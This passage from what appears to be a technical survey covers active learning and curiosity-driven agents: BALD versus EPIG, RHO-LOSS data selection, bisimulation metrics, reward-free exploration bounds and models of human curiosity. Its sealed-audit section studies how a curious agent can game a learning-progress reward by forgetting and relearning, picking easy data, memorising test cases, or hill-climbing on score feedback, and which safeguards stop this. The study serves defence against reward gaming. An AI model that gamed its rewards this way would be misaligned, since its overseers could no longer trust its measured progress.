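### Information about parameters and about predictions

A popular way to choose examples is called BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. It is the information gain described earlier, with labels in place of observations. For a candidate example $x$ with unknown label $y$, and a model with uncertain parameters $\theta$,

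$$\text{BALD}(x) = \mathbb{H}[p(y \mid x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\mathbb{H}[p(y \mid x, \theta)]\big]$$

The first term is the model's uncertainty about the label, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if the parameters were known exactly. Pure noise therefore scores zero, but information about any parameter counts equally, whether or not the task depends on that parameter.

Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, propose measuring information about predictions instead. The designer supplies a distribution $p_*$ of target inputs, the cases on which the model will have to make predictions. The expected predictive information gain, or EPIG, is

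$$\text{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{p_*(x_*)\,p(y \mid x)}\Big[\mathbb{H}[p(y_* \mid x_*)] - \mathbb{H}[p(y_* \mid x_*, x, y)]\Big]$$

where $x_*$ is a random target input and $y_*$ is its label. This is the amount by which the candidate's label should reduce the model's uncertainty about a typical target.

Suppose an output is a weighted sum of two unknowns, $A$ and $B$, plus noise with variance 1. The learner chooses the weights, so it can measure either unknown separately. Before any measurements, $A$ has variance 1 and $B$ has variance 9. The targets are noisy measurements of $A$ alone. All the distributions are Gaussian, so the scores have simple formulas:

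$$\text{BALD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 V \qquad \text{EPIG} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{V V_*}{V V_* - C^2}$$

Here $V$ is the variance of the measurement, including noise, $V_*$ is the variance of the target, and $C$ is the covariance between them.

| Measurement | $V$ | $V_*$ | $C$ | BALD | EPIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 bits | 0.21 bits |
| $B$ | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1.66 bits | 0 bits |

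A learner using BALD measures $B$ because it is more uncertain about $B$, while a learner using EPIG measures $A$. The EPIG score for $A$ is below 0.5 because the target has noise of its own, which no measurement of $A$ can predict.

The mistake wastes only one measurement here. That measurement reduces the variance of $B$ to 0.9 and the BALD score of measuring it again to 0.46 bits, so the learner then turns to $A$. But if there were 1,000 irrelevant unknowns like $B$, the learner would measure all of them before making its first useful measurement.

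Bickford Smith and colleagues give an example in which the amount of irrelevant information is unlimited. A model learns a curve whose values are related only at nearby points, and the targets all lie between 0 and 1. It takes $M$ measurements, at the points $M$, $2M$, $3M$ and so on. As $M$ increases, each measurement still provides about half a bit about the curve, so the total grows without limit, while the information about the targets falls to zero.

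MacKay (1992) drew the distinction between parameters and predictions in *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection*, which derives three criteria that differ in what the learner should gain information about. One measures information about all the parameters, and another measures the average information about predictions on a fixed set of inputs. EPIG replaces the fixed set with a distribution over inputs. MacKay warned that all three criteria assume the hypothesis space contains the correct hypothesis, and that this might be their main weakness. EPIG and the filters based on decisions make the same assumption.

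An example's relevance can change as the model learns, so permanently discarding irrelevant examples before training can remove some that would later become useful. Suppose the learner can measure $B$ or the sum $A + B$, but not $A$ alone. At first, the EPIG is zero for measuring $B$ and 0.03 bits for measuring the sum. Once the learner has measured the sum, the EPIG for measuring $B$ rises to 0.10 bits, because subtracting $B$ from the sum reveals $A$. Measuring the sum again would add only about 0.002 bits.

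### Pools full of irrelevant examples

Bickford Smith and colleagues first compared the criteria on a simple problem with two classes of points on a plane. When the pool contained 100,000 points, BALD was much worse than choosing at random, because it kept selecting points at the extreme edges. Bigger pools made BALD's results worse because they contained more unusual points. EPIG did not have this problem.

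They then trained a network to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, using a pool of 4,000 images of each digit from 0 to 9. Four fifths of the pool was irrelevant, and the labeller would mark those images "neither". EPIG clearly beat both BALD and random choice over a budget of 300 labels. Its lead over BALD was smaller when all ten digits were relevant.

EPIG still did well when Bickford Smith and colleagues withheld the target distribution and drew the target inputs from the whole pool. However, the labels carried some information about relevance, because all eight unwanted digits had the same label. The model therefore gained nothing by learning to tell a 3 from a 5, which would have counted as progress if each digit had had its own label.

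How the model represents the examples also matters. Ashouritaklimi and Rainforth (2025), in *Active Learning with Task-Driven Representations for Messy Pools*, start with an encoder trained on the unlabelled pool. If most of the pool is irrelevant, the encoder mainly represents irrelevant differences, just as a model trained on video playing behind a robot arm may mainly learn about the video. They therefore retrain the encoder during active learning, using the labels collected so far. The table gives the final accuracy in three tests, averaged over four runs.

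| Task and irrelevant material | Fixed encoder, random choice | Fixed encoder, EPIG | Retrained encoder, random choice | Retrained encoder, EPIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell 5s from 6s in a pool that also contains pictures of clothing | 92.8% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 99.6% |
| Recognise five kinds of object in a pool with 100 other kinds | 74.6% | 76.2% | 77.1% | 80.9% |
| Find fluid around the lungs in X-rays that vary in many other ways | 74.7% | 77.8% | 81.7% | 83.2% |

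In the last two tests, retraining the encoder helped more than replacing random choice with EPIG. The two changes worked best together.

The digit test also shows that choosing examples on the right subject is not enough. Another method, SIMILAR, used 486 of its 500 labels on 5s and 6s and reached 93.8% accuracy. The retrained encoder with EPIG used only 206 labels on those digits and reached 99.6%. Some of the difference may come from the encoder, but the model also needs examples it has not already learned to classify, and images of clothing may help it learn what is not a digit.

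Calculating EPIG requires estimating how a model's predictions would change if it learned each possible label. This takes a lot of computation if every estimate requires retraining. *When, Where, How* (2026) applies EPIG to models that take labelled examples from a table as input and predict its missing entries. A hypothetical label can be added to the input as another example, without changing the model's parameters.

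### Points worth learning

When labels already exist but there are too many examples to train on, one approach is to select the examples whose own loss (prediction error) falls most after the model learns from them. Mussati, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) object in *Prediction-Oriented Subsampling from Data Streams* that this treats each example as the only case the model will ever have to predict. An example irrelevant to the task can then get a high score. The learning-progress rewards described earlier have the same weakness when they measure progress on whatever the agent is studying.

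Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, instead select the examples that should most improve predictions on a holdout set, which is data kept aside from training. Training on every candidate to see what happens would take far too long. Bayes' rule provides a shortcut, because the help that an example gives in predicting the holdout set equals the help that the holdout set gives in predicting the example. They therefore train a second, often smaller model on the holdout set and use its loss for comparison:

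$$\text{score}(x,y) = L[y \mid x; \mathcal{D}_t] - L[y \mid x; \mathcal{D}_{\text{ho}}]$$

Here $L$ is the loss on the example, $\mathcal{D}_t$ is the data the main model has trained on so far, and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{ho}}$ is the holdout set. The method, RHO-LOSS (reducible holdout loss selection), trains on the examples with the highest scores. The losses in this table are invented to show how it works.

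| Example | Main model's loss | Holdout model's loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already learned | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Wrong label | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Unlike anything in the holdout set | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Learnable, worth learning and not yet learned | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 |

A method that selected the largest loss would choose the wrong label.

Mindermann and colleagues' largest test used Clothing-1M, a collection of over a million web photographs of clothes, many with wrong labels. On average across several network designs, RHO-LOSS reached the same accuracy as random selection in 18 times fewer training steps. One of the networks reached a final accuracy of 72% with RHO-LOSS and 70% with random selection. RHO-LOSS reduced computation by a smaller factor, 2.7, partly because it scores ten candidates for every one it trains on. On CIFAR-100, a cleaner set of photographs, it reached 52.5% accuracy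 in 77 passes through the data, while random selection took 133.

These tests are better evidence about noise and repetition than about relevance. One of them treated less common classes as less relevant. Mindermann and colleagues kept all the images from 20 classes but only 6% of those from the other 80, and RHO-LOSS selected somewhat fewer images from the rare classes than random selection did. Filtering with a holdout set drawn from the same source as the training data cannot identify a distractor that is common in both. If 90% of a web collection is celebrity gossip, about 90% of its holdout set will be gossip too, and learning more gossip will improve the score. To filter for relevance, the designer has to draw the holdout set from the task.

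Selecting examples by their labels can also distort what a model learns. Mussati and colleagues point out that the selected labels may no longer occur in their true proportions. For example, if people disagree about whether a blurred digit is a 1 or a 7, a method that prefers one of the labels will make the model too confident. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge this bias but note that a biased selection can sometimes improve test results.

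Later researchers have adapted the method in several ways:

- *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) uses the same difference in losses to choose which past experiences an agent should learn from again.
- *No Train No Gain* (2023) tests RHO-LOSS on language models and, in its main comparison, deducts the cost of scoring candidates from the training budget. Savings in training steps alone can be misleading if the scoring uses the same computers.
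- *Data curation via joint example selection further accelerates multimodal learning* (2024) scores whole batches of images and captions together, using a reference model trained on a curated collection. This speeds up training and works better than scoring each example separately.
- *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025) removes the need for a separate reference model. The language model being trained estimates the holdout loss by in-context learning (adapting to examples in its input), so the scores can change as the model improves.

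### Progress on a sealed audit

These methods help a learner choose its data. A curious agent rewarded for progress also has an incentive to raise the reward without learning anything useful. In *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) study when this is impossible. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to become unreliable once people or machines try to maximise it.

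Their agent can train on anything, but a fixed set of cases, the audit, determines its reward. The agent cannot choose, change or inspect these cases. Let $\mathcal{E}(\theta_t)$ be the average loss on the audit after update $t$. The reward for each update is the fall in that loss:

$$r_t = \mathcal{E}(\theta_{t-1}) - \mathcal{E}(\theta_t)$$

If an update makes the loss rise, the reward is negative. The total over $T$ updates is

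$$\begin{aligned}
\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t &= \big[\mathcal{E}(\theta_0)-\mathcal{E}(\theta_1)\big] + \big[\mathcal{E}(\theta_1)-\mathcal{E}(\theta_2)\big] + \dots + \big[\mathcal{E}(\theta_{T-1})-\mathcal{E}(\theta_T)\big] \\
&= \mathcal{E}(\theta_0) - \mathcal{E}(\theta_T)
\end{aligned}$$

because every loss between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The total reward is therefore exactly the total improvement on the audit. If the loss starts at 2 bits per case and 0.5 bits of that is irreducible, the agent can earn at most 1.5 bits per case, however long it runs.

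The encryption device would earn the agent no reward under this rule unless the audit happened to contain its output. The agent also would not gain by sitting in a dark room, because the cases stay the same whatever it observes.

In practice, an audit is a finite sample of the cases that matter, and a model may do better on the sample than on the rest. Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference between the sample loss and the true loss for any model the agent could become. Mittal and Gupta prove that, regardless of the number of updates, the reward can exceed the true improvement by at most $2\Delta$, because the sample loss can be off by up to $\Delta$ at the start and up to $\Delta$ at the end.

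For $N$ possible models and a maximum loss of $R$, they show that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\Delta \le R\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of cases in the sample. Take a maximum loss of 4.6, as in their experiments, a million possible models and a 95% probability. With 512 cases the reward could exceed the true improvement by 1.2, and with 51,200 cases by 0.12. But a network with a million parameters has vastly more than a million possible states. Even if each parameter could only be 0 or 1, the limit for 512 cases would be about 239, which is useless when no loss can exceed 4.6. The guarantee is therefore practical only if something restricts the models the agent can reach or the information it gets about the sample.

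### How the guarantee fails

The proof depends on subtracting losses, using the same cases throughout, and keeping the agent from fitting its model to the sample. Mittal and Gupta tested what happens when each condition fails.

| Change to the reward | Reward | True improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Count gains but ignore losses | 1.42 | −0.07 |
| Measure progress on the agent's own data | 29 to 30 | About 0.7 |
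| Let the model train on the test cases | 2.39 | −1.50 |

If the reward counts gains in performance but ignores losses, an agent can earn it repeatedly by forgetting something and relearning it. If the reward measures progress on the agent's own data, the agent can choose data that are easy to improve on. If the agent can study the test cases, it can memorise the answers and become worse at everything else.

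An agent may not need to see the cases to exploit them. In another experiment, an attacker tried 8,000 changes to a model and learned only its score on the same 200 cases after each one. By keeping the changes that raised the score, the attacker pushed the reward 3.24 above the true improvement, past the calculated limit of 1.64, in all 20 runs. Rounding the scores, or releasing a score only once, stopped the attack. With at least 3,200 cases, the gap between the reward and the true improvement also stayed below the limit in every run.

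Replacing old cases creates a different risk because the agent can earn reward for relearning what it forgot. Suppose the designer alternates between questions about the lock and questions about the lights. While the questions are about the lights, the agent can forget the lock's rule without losing reward, then relearn it for new reward when the lock questions return. If the designer kept the old questions and added new ones, the agent would lose reward when it forgot the rule.

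Mittal and Gupta also tested the reward as a way to choose training data. A model was trained on 24 kinds of learnable grid puzzle and 8 kinds of random grid. The table shows its accuracy on the active cells of the puzzles and the share of training spent on random grids, averaged over 20 runs.

| How the system chose what to practise | Accuracy | Practice on random grids |
|---|---|---|
| Progress on the audit | 38.7% | 21.9% |
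| Prediction error | 33.8% | 50.4% |
| Unfamiliarity (random network distillation) | 37.1% | 25.1% |
| Pathak and colleagues' curiosity reward | 34.7% | 17.9% |
| At random | 37.6% | 25.0% |
| Learnable puzzles only | 39.1% | 0% |

Rewarding progress on the audit gave the best accuracy of any reward, but that accuracy was only 1.1 percentage points higher than with random choice, and the system still practised a lot on noise. The experiment had no learnable distractors, because every learnable puzzle counted towards success. Removing half the learnable puzzles from the audit, while keeping them available for practice, would test whether the system learns to ignore structure that does not matter.

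### Choosing the cases

A sealed audit can guarantee that the agent is improving on the chosen cases, but not that these are the right cases. If every case were about a carpet's pattern, the agent would earn reward for studying the carpet, and all the theorem's conditions would still hold. Mittal and Gupta say they do not certify that an audit covers everything its users care about, or that an agent that does well on it is safe.

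The designer therefore has to make the same judgement as with weighted compression progress or a list of target problems for self-play. An audit has an advantage over weights because the agent cannot create more data of a kind that earns a high reward. Writing questions may also be easier than writing a reward function. But the questions can omit something important, as the cleaning robot's reward omitted the vase.

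Drawing the cases from real use reduces the chance of omitting a common situation, but it gives rare situations little weight. Mindermann and colleagues raise this concern about data on minority groups, and suggest that designers could use the holdout set to specify that all groups are equally important. For example, a hospital that drew its cases from last year's patients would reward a diagnostic model mainly for getting better at common illnesses. If a rare illness is just as important to detect, the hospital has to add more cases of it or give those cases more weight.

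## Curiosity when the future task is unknown

The filters that best exclude learnable distractors rely on information from outside the agent, such as a learning target, a list of goalpost problems or a set of audit questions. But designers most want curiosity when rewards are rare or nobody has set a task yet. A household robot might spend a week in a house before its owner asks it for anything. Until then, nobody can say that the carpet is irrelevant, because the owner's first request might be to find a matching rug. The robot also cannot learn what affects its reward until it has explored enough to find some reward.

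### A filter that erases everything

This circle causes a specific failure in agents that learn what to ignore from their rewards. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, study encoders based on a bisimulation metric, a distance between situations that counts only differences in present and future reward. They give the example of a robot pouring coffee. Clutter on the counter and the colour of the walls do not change what the robot should do, so its encoder should give nearly the same features to views that differ only in these ways. Under the agent's current policy, the distance between situations $i$ and $j$ is

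$$d(i,j) = |r_i - r_j| + \gamma \, W_d(P_i, P_j)$$

where $r_i$ is the expected reward in situation $i$, $P_i$ is the distribution of situations that may follow it, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. $W_d$ measures how far apart the two distributions are, using the same distance $d$. Training adjusts the encoder until the distances between features match this formula.

Before the agent has found any reward, $r_i - r_j$ is zero for every pair. The distance between two situations then depends only on the discounted distance between the situations that follow them, and the same holds at every later step, so every distance is zero. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prove that no distance can exceed the largest difference in reward divided by $1-\gamma$. In a maze with a reward only at the exit, the entrance and the last corridor would get identical features. A policy that receives only these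 features cannot choose to turn left in one place and right in the other. This makes the agent less likely to reach the exit, and until it does, the encoder gets no training signal to distinguish the two places.

They tested an existing method of this kind on a task in which an agent balances a pole on a cart, after shrinking the range of angles that earned reward to 1% of its usual size. The method struggled even without distractors. A standard algorithm with no relevance filter solved that version of the task but failed once they added random numbers to its observations. The experiment confirms that rare rewards can break the filter, but it is not a clean example of collapse, because the features grew out of control instead of shrinking to a point.

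Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong's remedy limits the size of the features, adds an inverse model like that of Pathak and colleagues, and rewards the agent for prediction error. On a second task, in which a car had to escape a valley, every version without the curiosity reward scored near zero. The agent therefore needed curiosity before its relevance filter had any rewards to learn from. But the metric includes the curiosity reward like any other reward, so a difference in how surprising two situations are also counts as relevant. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong expect this effect to fade as the agent learns to predict its environment. If the features included a distractor that the agent was slow to learn to predict, the effect could last as long as that learning took.

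Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, prevent the collapse by replacing the rewards in the formula with samples from a noisy prediction of reward. They prove that the noise keeps the expected distances above zero even where every reward is zero. Their system outperformed its rivals on six simulated robot-arm tasks, with best success rates of 98.4% on a pushing task and 87.9% on a stick-pulling task. But noise contains no information about what matters. If the predictions have the same average and spread everywhere, the expected difference in predicted reward is the same for every pair of situations, whether they differ in the position of the arm or the colour of the wall.

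Liang and colleagues also give the agent an exploration bonus and prove that it leaves the best policy for the task unchanged. When there is no task and every task reward is zero, their formula gives all actions in a situation the same value, so an agent that maximised the bonus perfectly would have no reason to explore. In reward-free mazes their agent still covered more ground than the other methods, including 87% of one maze compared with 71% for the next best method. Its success must have come from something the proof doesn't cover, such as imperfect learning or changes in the bonus during training. The agent received its coordinates instead of images, so these mazes contained no visual distractors to ignore.

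### The price of preparing for any task

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much more an agent has to explore if it does not know its task. The agent first explores without any reward. Someone then chooses a reward function, possibly the most awkward one imaginable, and the agent has to find a policy whose total reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best, without collecting more data. Let $S$ be the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the number of steps in an episode (one complete run). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of episodes the agent needs is

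$$\frac{S A H^2}{\epsilon^2} \ \text{ for a known reward, and at least } \ \frac{S^2 A H^2}{\epsilon^2} \ \text{ for any reward.}$$

Not knowing the task therefore multiplies the exploration an agent needs by at least the number of states. With 1,000 states, preparing for every possible reward takes at least 1,000 times as much exploration as preparing for one.

Suppose an agent is in a lobby with several buttons. Each button sends it to one of 1,000 rooms at random, with slightly different odds. If the agent knows which rooms contain rewards, it only has to estimate each button's average reward, which takes about $1/\epsilon^2$ presses per button. If any combination of rooms might turn out to contain rewards, the agent has to estimate the odds of reaching every room, accurately enough that the combined error stays small for any combination. This takes about $1{,}000/\epsilon^2$ presses per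 button. Jin and colleagues prove that no method of exploring can avoid these extra presses. In a building with many such lobbies, the number of presses grows in proportion to the number of lobbies in both cases.

Distractors increase the extra exploration an agent needs when its future task is unknown. For example, a picture frame might show one of ten images, whatever the agent does. If the agent treats each combination of place and picture as a separate state, it has ten times as many states. By these formulas, it then needs 10 times as much exploration to prepare for a known task and 100 times as much to prepare for any task.

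Jin and colleagues' algorithm ignores states that are very hard to reach, which it can do without knowing the task. If even the best route to a state succeeds only one time in a million, the state can hardly affect the total reward of any policy, so the agent need not learn about it. This rule would stop a robot from studying a room it can almost never reach, but it would not stop the robot from studying the carpet it crosses every day.

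A rough idea of the task may be almost as good as knowing it exactly. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, consider environments whose rules can change from one step of an episode to the next. They prove that preparing for any reward in such environments takes at least about $H^3S^2A/\epsilon^2$ episodes, which matches the best existing method. If the agent knows in advance that the reward will come from a fixed list, and the list is not too long, their algorithm needs about

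$$\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2} + \frac{H^4S^2A}{\epsilon}$$

episodes. The first term is the same as for a single known reward. The second matters less and less as the required accuracy increases.

With 1,000 states, 10 steps per episode, and a maximum total reward of 10, the list reduces the number of episodes about 500-fold if the agent has to come within 0.0001 of the best policy. If it only has to come within 0.1, the second term dominates and the list saves no episodes, at least with this algorithm.

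All these results assume that each state may be unlike every other. A house with 30 light switches has over a billion combinations of settings, but an agent that knew each switch worked independently could learn about them one at a time. The bounds therefore describe how much exploration an agent needs when it cannot assume any such structure.

### The defence of apparently useless learning

Knowledge that seems useless when someone acquires it sometimes becomes valuable later. *A rational analysis of curiosity* (Dubey and Griffiths, 2017) opens with the example of Alexander Fleming, who returned from a vacation in 1928 and noticed that mould in a dirty dish was keeping the surrounding bacteria away. That observation led to penicillin. Schmidhuber's defence of curiosity relies on this kind of delayed benefit, because he expects that explaining past experience better will help with later tasks.

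Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who study evolutionary search, make the stronger argument that the stepping stones to an ambitious goal often do not resemble the goal, so a search that keeps only what looks closer to it will discard them. Suppose the exit of a maze is just behind a wall, and the only route to it starts in the opposite direction. An agent rewarded for getting closer to the exit stays at the wall, while one that looks for places it has never visited eventually finds the way round. A relevance filter based on resemblance to the goal can fail in the same way as the first agent.

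This is a good argument for exploring widely, but it does not show that all learning is equally worthwhile. Historians of science write about the mould that led to penicillin, and rarely about the many curiosities that led nowhere. Fleming was also a professor of bacteriology, so a mould that stopped bacteria from growing was relevant to his existing work. His story supports paying attention to surprises in a field one already cares about more than it supports studying anything that can be learned, such as the pattern of a carpet.

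The defence also depends on whether the agent could learn the same thing later. If the archive in the two-room building will still be there next year, a robot can wait until it needs a page. Learning in advance makes more sense when it takes a long time or when the opportunity will soon disappear, as with a contaminated dish. There is almost no case for learning in advance with the encryption device, because the agent will never use the random keys again.

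Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues, who build robots that develop in stages as children do, emphasise instead that a real robot has far more it could learn than time to learn it. A reward for learning progress is therefore not enough to direct the robot. They argue that it also needs developmental limits on what it can sense or do at first, and guidance from people.

For example, if each of a robot arm's seven joints can take ten positions, the arm has 10 million postures. Trying one per second would take almost four months. If the designer locks four of the joints at first, only 1,000 postures remain, and the robot can try them all in 17 minutes. It can then unlock another joint and use what it has learned. A person can narrow the search further by putting a cup in front of the robot or showing it how to open a drawer.

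These limits do not require anyone to name the robot's future task, but they still contain information about it. A person who offers a cup probably expects the robot to handle cups someday. Evolution may have shaped the stages of a child's development to suit skills that helped earlier generations. Like Ridel and Cohen's list, Oudeyer's proposal therefore narrows the possible tasks without choosing one. It can also omit something the robot will need, as lists often do. If a teacher never shows the robot a fire extinguisher, the robot may be unprepared for a fire.

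People are drawn to structure even when they have no task. *Attention bias towards structure explained by an intrinsic reward for learning* (Li and Gureckis, 2019) describes experiments in which adults paid more attention to a location where items appeared in regular groups of three than to one where the order was random. In some cases this preference continued after both locations began showing the same type of sequence. Li and Gureckis reproduced both effects with a simulated learner rewarded for reducing its uncertainty, although they chose its response times arbitrarily. Their results suggest that something like a reward for learning progress partly guides human attention, but they do not show whether the benefits of this habit outweigh its drawbacks.

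### Estimating what the agent will need

If nobody can name the task, an agent might still estimate how likely it is to need each piece of knowledge. Dubey and Griffiths propose that human curiosity works this way. In their model, a person meets various stimuli and earns a reward for responding correctly to each one. The person's chance of knowing the right response to stimulus $k$ after $h_k$ exposures is

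$$c_k = 1 - e^{-h_k}$$

Let $p_k$ be the need probability, the chance that stimulus $k$ will come up in the future. The value of everything the person knows is the sum of $p_k c_k$ over all the stimuli. Curiosity about a stimulus is the rate at which this value grows with further exposure:

$$\Omega_k = p_k \, e^{-h_k}$$

Curiosity is therefore high when the person will probably need the knowledge and does not have it yet.

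Suppose a robot estimates a need probability of 0.2 for a door mechanism and 0.001 for the carpet. If it always studies whatever has the higher curiosity value, it studies the door six times before it first looks at the carpet. Looking at the carpet eventually still gives the robot a small chance of learning something unexpectedly useful.

The model also predicts when people should prefer unfamiliar stimuli. If every stimulus is equally likely to come up, people should be most curious about the ones they know least about. If the need probability is instead proportional to past exposure $h_k$, curiosity is proportional to $h_k e^{-h_k}$, which peaks when the person is about 63% confident.

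To test this, Dubey and Griffiths recruited 298 people online and showed them 40 trivia questions. Participants rated their confidence and curiosity for each question. They could then reveal as many answers as they liked, waiting 10 seconds for each. Afterwards, they took a test on 10 of the questions, earning 8 cents per correct answer. Before participants chose which answers to reveal, Dubey and Griffiths told one group that questions they had felt confident about were more likely to be on the test, and told the other that all questions were equally likely.

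Dubey and Griffiths excluded people who had revealed almost none or almost all of the answers, leaving 220. The first group was most likely to reveal answers to questions they had been moderately confident about. The second group revealed fewer answers as their confidence rose. Both patterns fit the model.

The experiment shows that people adjust what they learn when they know how they will use it. It is weaker evidence about curiosity for its own sake, because the answers were worth money. In the second group, each question had a one in four chance of appearing in the test, so learning an unknown answer was worth about 2 cents. When people rated their curiosity, before the test gave them a reason to prefer some questions, both groups gave the highest ratings to questions they were moderately confident about.

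The participants also did not have to estimate the need probabilities, since Dubey and Griffiths told them how the test would select questions. A robot would have to estimate them itself. Relying on how often it encounters something could mislead it, because it sees the carpet constantly but almost never has to respond to it. It could instead count how often it has needed each kind of knowledge, but this works only if it has already done some tasks and future tasks resemble them. The estimate is least reliable for things the robot has never needed, which are mostly what the stepping-stone argument is about.

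### Borrowing human judgement

Another substitute for a known task is a general sense of what people find worthwhile. *OMNI* (2023) points out that a task can be learnable without being interesting, and that interestingness is hard to define or measure. It proposes using a language model, which has learned many human judgements from its training text, to choose among learnable tasks. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extends this to systems that write new tasks and the code for their environments. A language model compares each new task with the most similar ones in an archive and judges whether it is interestingly different. The growing archive serves as a set of stepping stones, an idea for which the paper cites Stanley and Lehman.

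Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that this has worked but doubt that it will generalise. Humans and AI systems learn differently and have learned different things, so a subject that would teach a person a lot may teach an AI little. They add that current language models have no special insight into what they themselves could still learn. Human taste may also be a poor guide in fields that no human has explored.

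These objections are strongest when the language model has to predict what an AI will be able to learn. They matter less if the model only judges what is worth learning, and learnability is checked separately by measuring the AI's progress. If people will eventually set the tasks, their idea of what is worthwhile is a reasonable clue to what those tasks will be. A language model would probably rank a drug trial above the shoe returns of customers whose surnames begin with K. But it could also reject an unfashionable topic that would have helped the AI learn something useful later, and a system that generates its own tasks could learn to write ones that only sound interesting.

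### Connection with what the agent already knows

Herrmann and Schmidhuber's own proposal needs neither a task nor a human judge. They distinguish three kinds of new object, $o$, by how the object relates to the agent's compressed record of the past, $B$:

- A random object cannot be compressed, with or without the record.
- An isolated object contains a pattern of its own, so the agent can compress it without any help from the record.
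- A connected object helps to compress the record, or the record helps to compress the object.

They consider the connected kind the most interesting. This fits Fleming's mould, which mattered because of what he already knew about bacteria.

In the theory described earlier, the chance of further progress depends on the stagnation length, which is how much model complexity the agent has added since its last breakthrough. The size and number of earlier breakthroughs make almost no difference. This contrasts with systems such as CURIOUS, which practises most where its performance has recently changed the most.

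How much further progress the agent should expect also depends on which objects it considers likely. If it assumes that short objects are likely, it should expect the next breakthrough, if there is one, to save only about 2 bits. If it assumes that objects with short programs are likely, it should expect to save about half the difference between the current length of the description and the complexity it has already searched, or about 50 bits if the difference is 100. If it also assumes that programs with long running times are less likely, the theory predicts almost no further progress, although the experiments showed a milder decline.

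However, their measure does not separate isolated patterns from connected ones. It is the expected compression progress on $B$ and $o$ together, so a bit saved within the new object counts as much as a bit saved by linking it to the record. Suppose a robot has a 50,000-bit record of which lights were on in a building, and it cannot compress the record further on its own. It considers three new objects of 10,000 bits each. The table shows how many bits the best description would save, and how many of those depend on storing the object and the record together.

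| New object | Length of the object and record after compression | Total saving | Saving from the connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A page of coin flips | 60,000 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| A repeating carpet pattern | 50,200 bits | 9,800 bits | 0 bits |
| A timetable that partly explains the lights | 54,000 bits | 6,000 bits | 6,000 bits |

The carpet is more interesting than the timetable when interest is measured by total saving. Herrmann and Schmidhuber's theorems and experiments do not address this difference. The theorems treat the record and the new object as a single string, and the experiments measure progress on the outputs of individual programs.

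The stagnation length gives some protection because the robot would soon stop making progress on the carpet and move on. It would not help with an archive where every page had a new pattern, since each page would bring another breakthrough.

A designer could reward only the saving in the last column:

$$C(B) + C(o) - C(B,o)$$

where $C(B)$ and $C(o)$ are the compressed lengths of the record and the object separately, and $C(B,o)$ is their compressed length together. The carpet would then earn nothing. But the encryption device would still earn a large reward, because its key is connected to the stream already in the record.

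This reward would also depend heavily on what the agent happened to study first. If a robot had already recorded ten carpets from the same factory, an eleventh would connect closely to its record, while its first fire extinguisher might not connect at all. Connection with past experience is therefore a useful guide only if that experience already includes things the robot's future tasks will involve.
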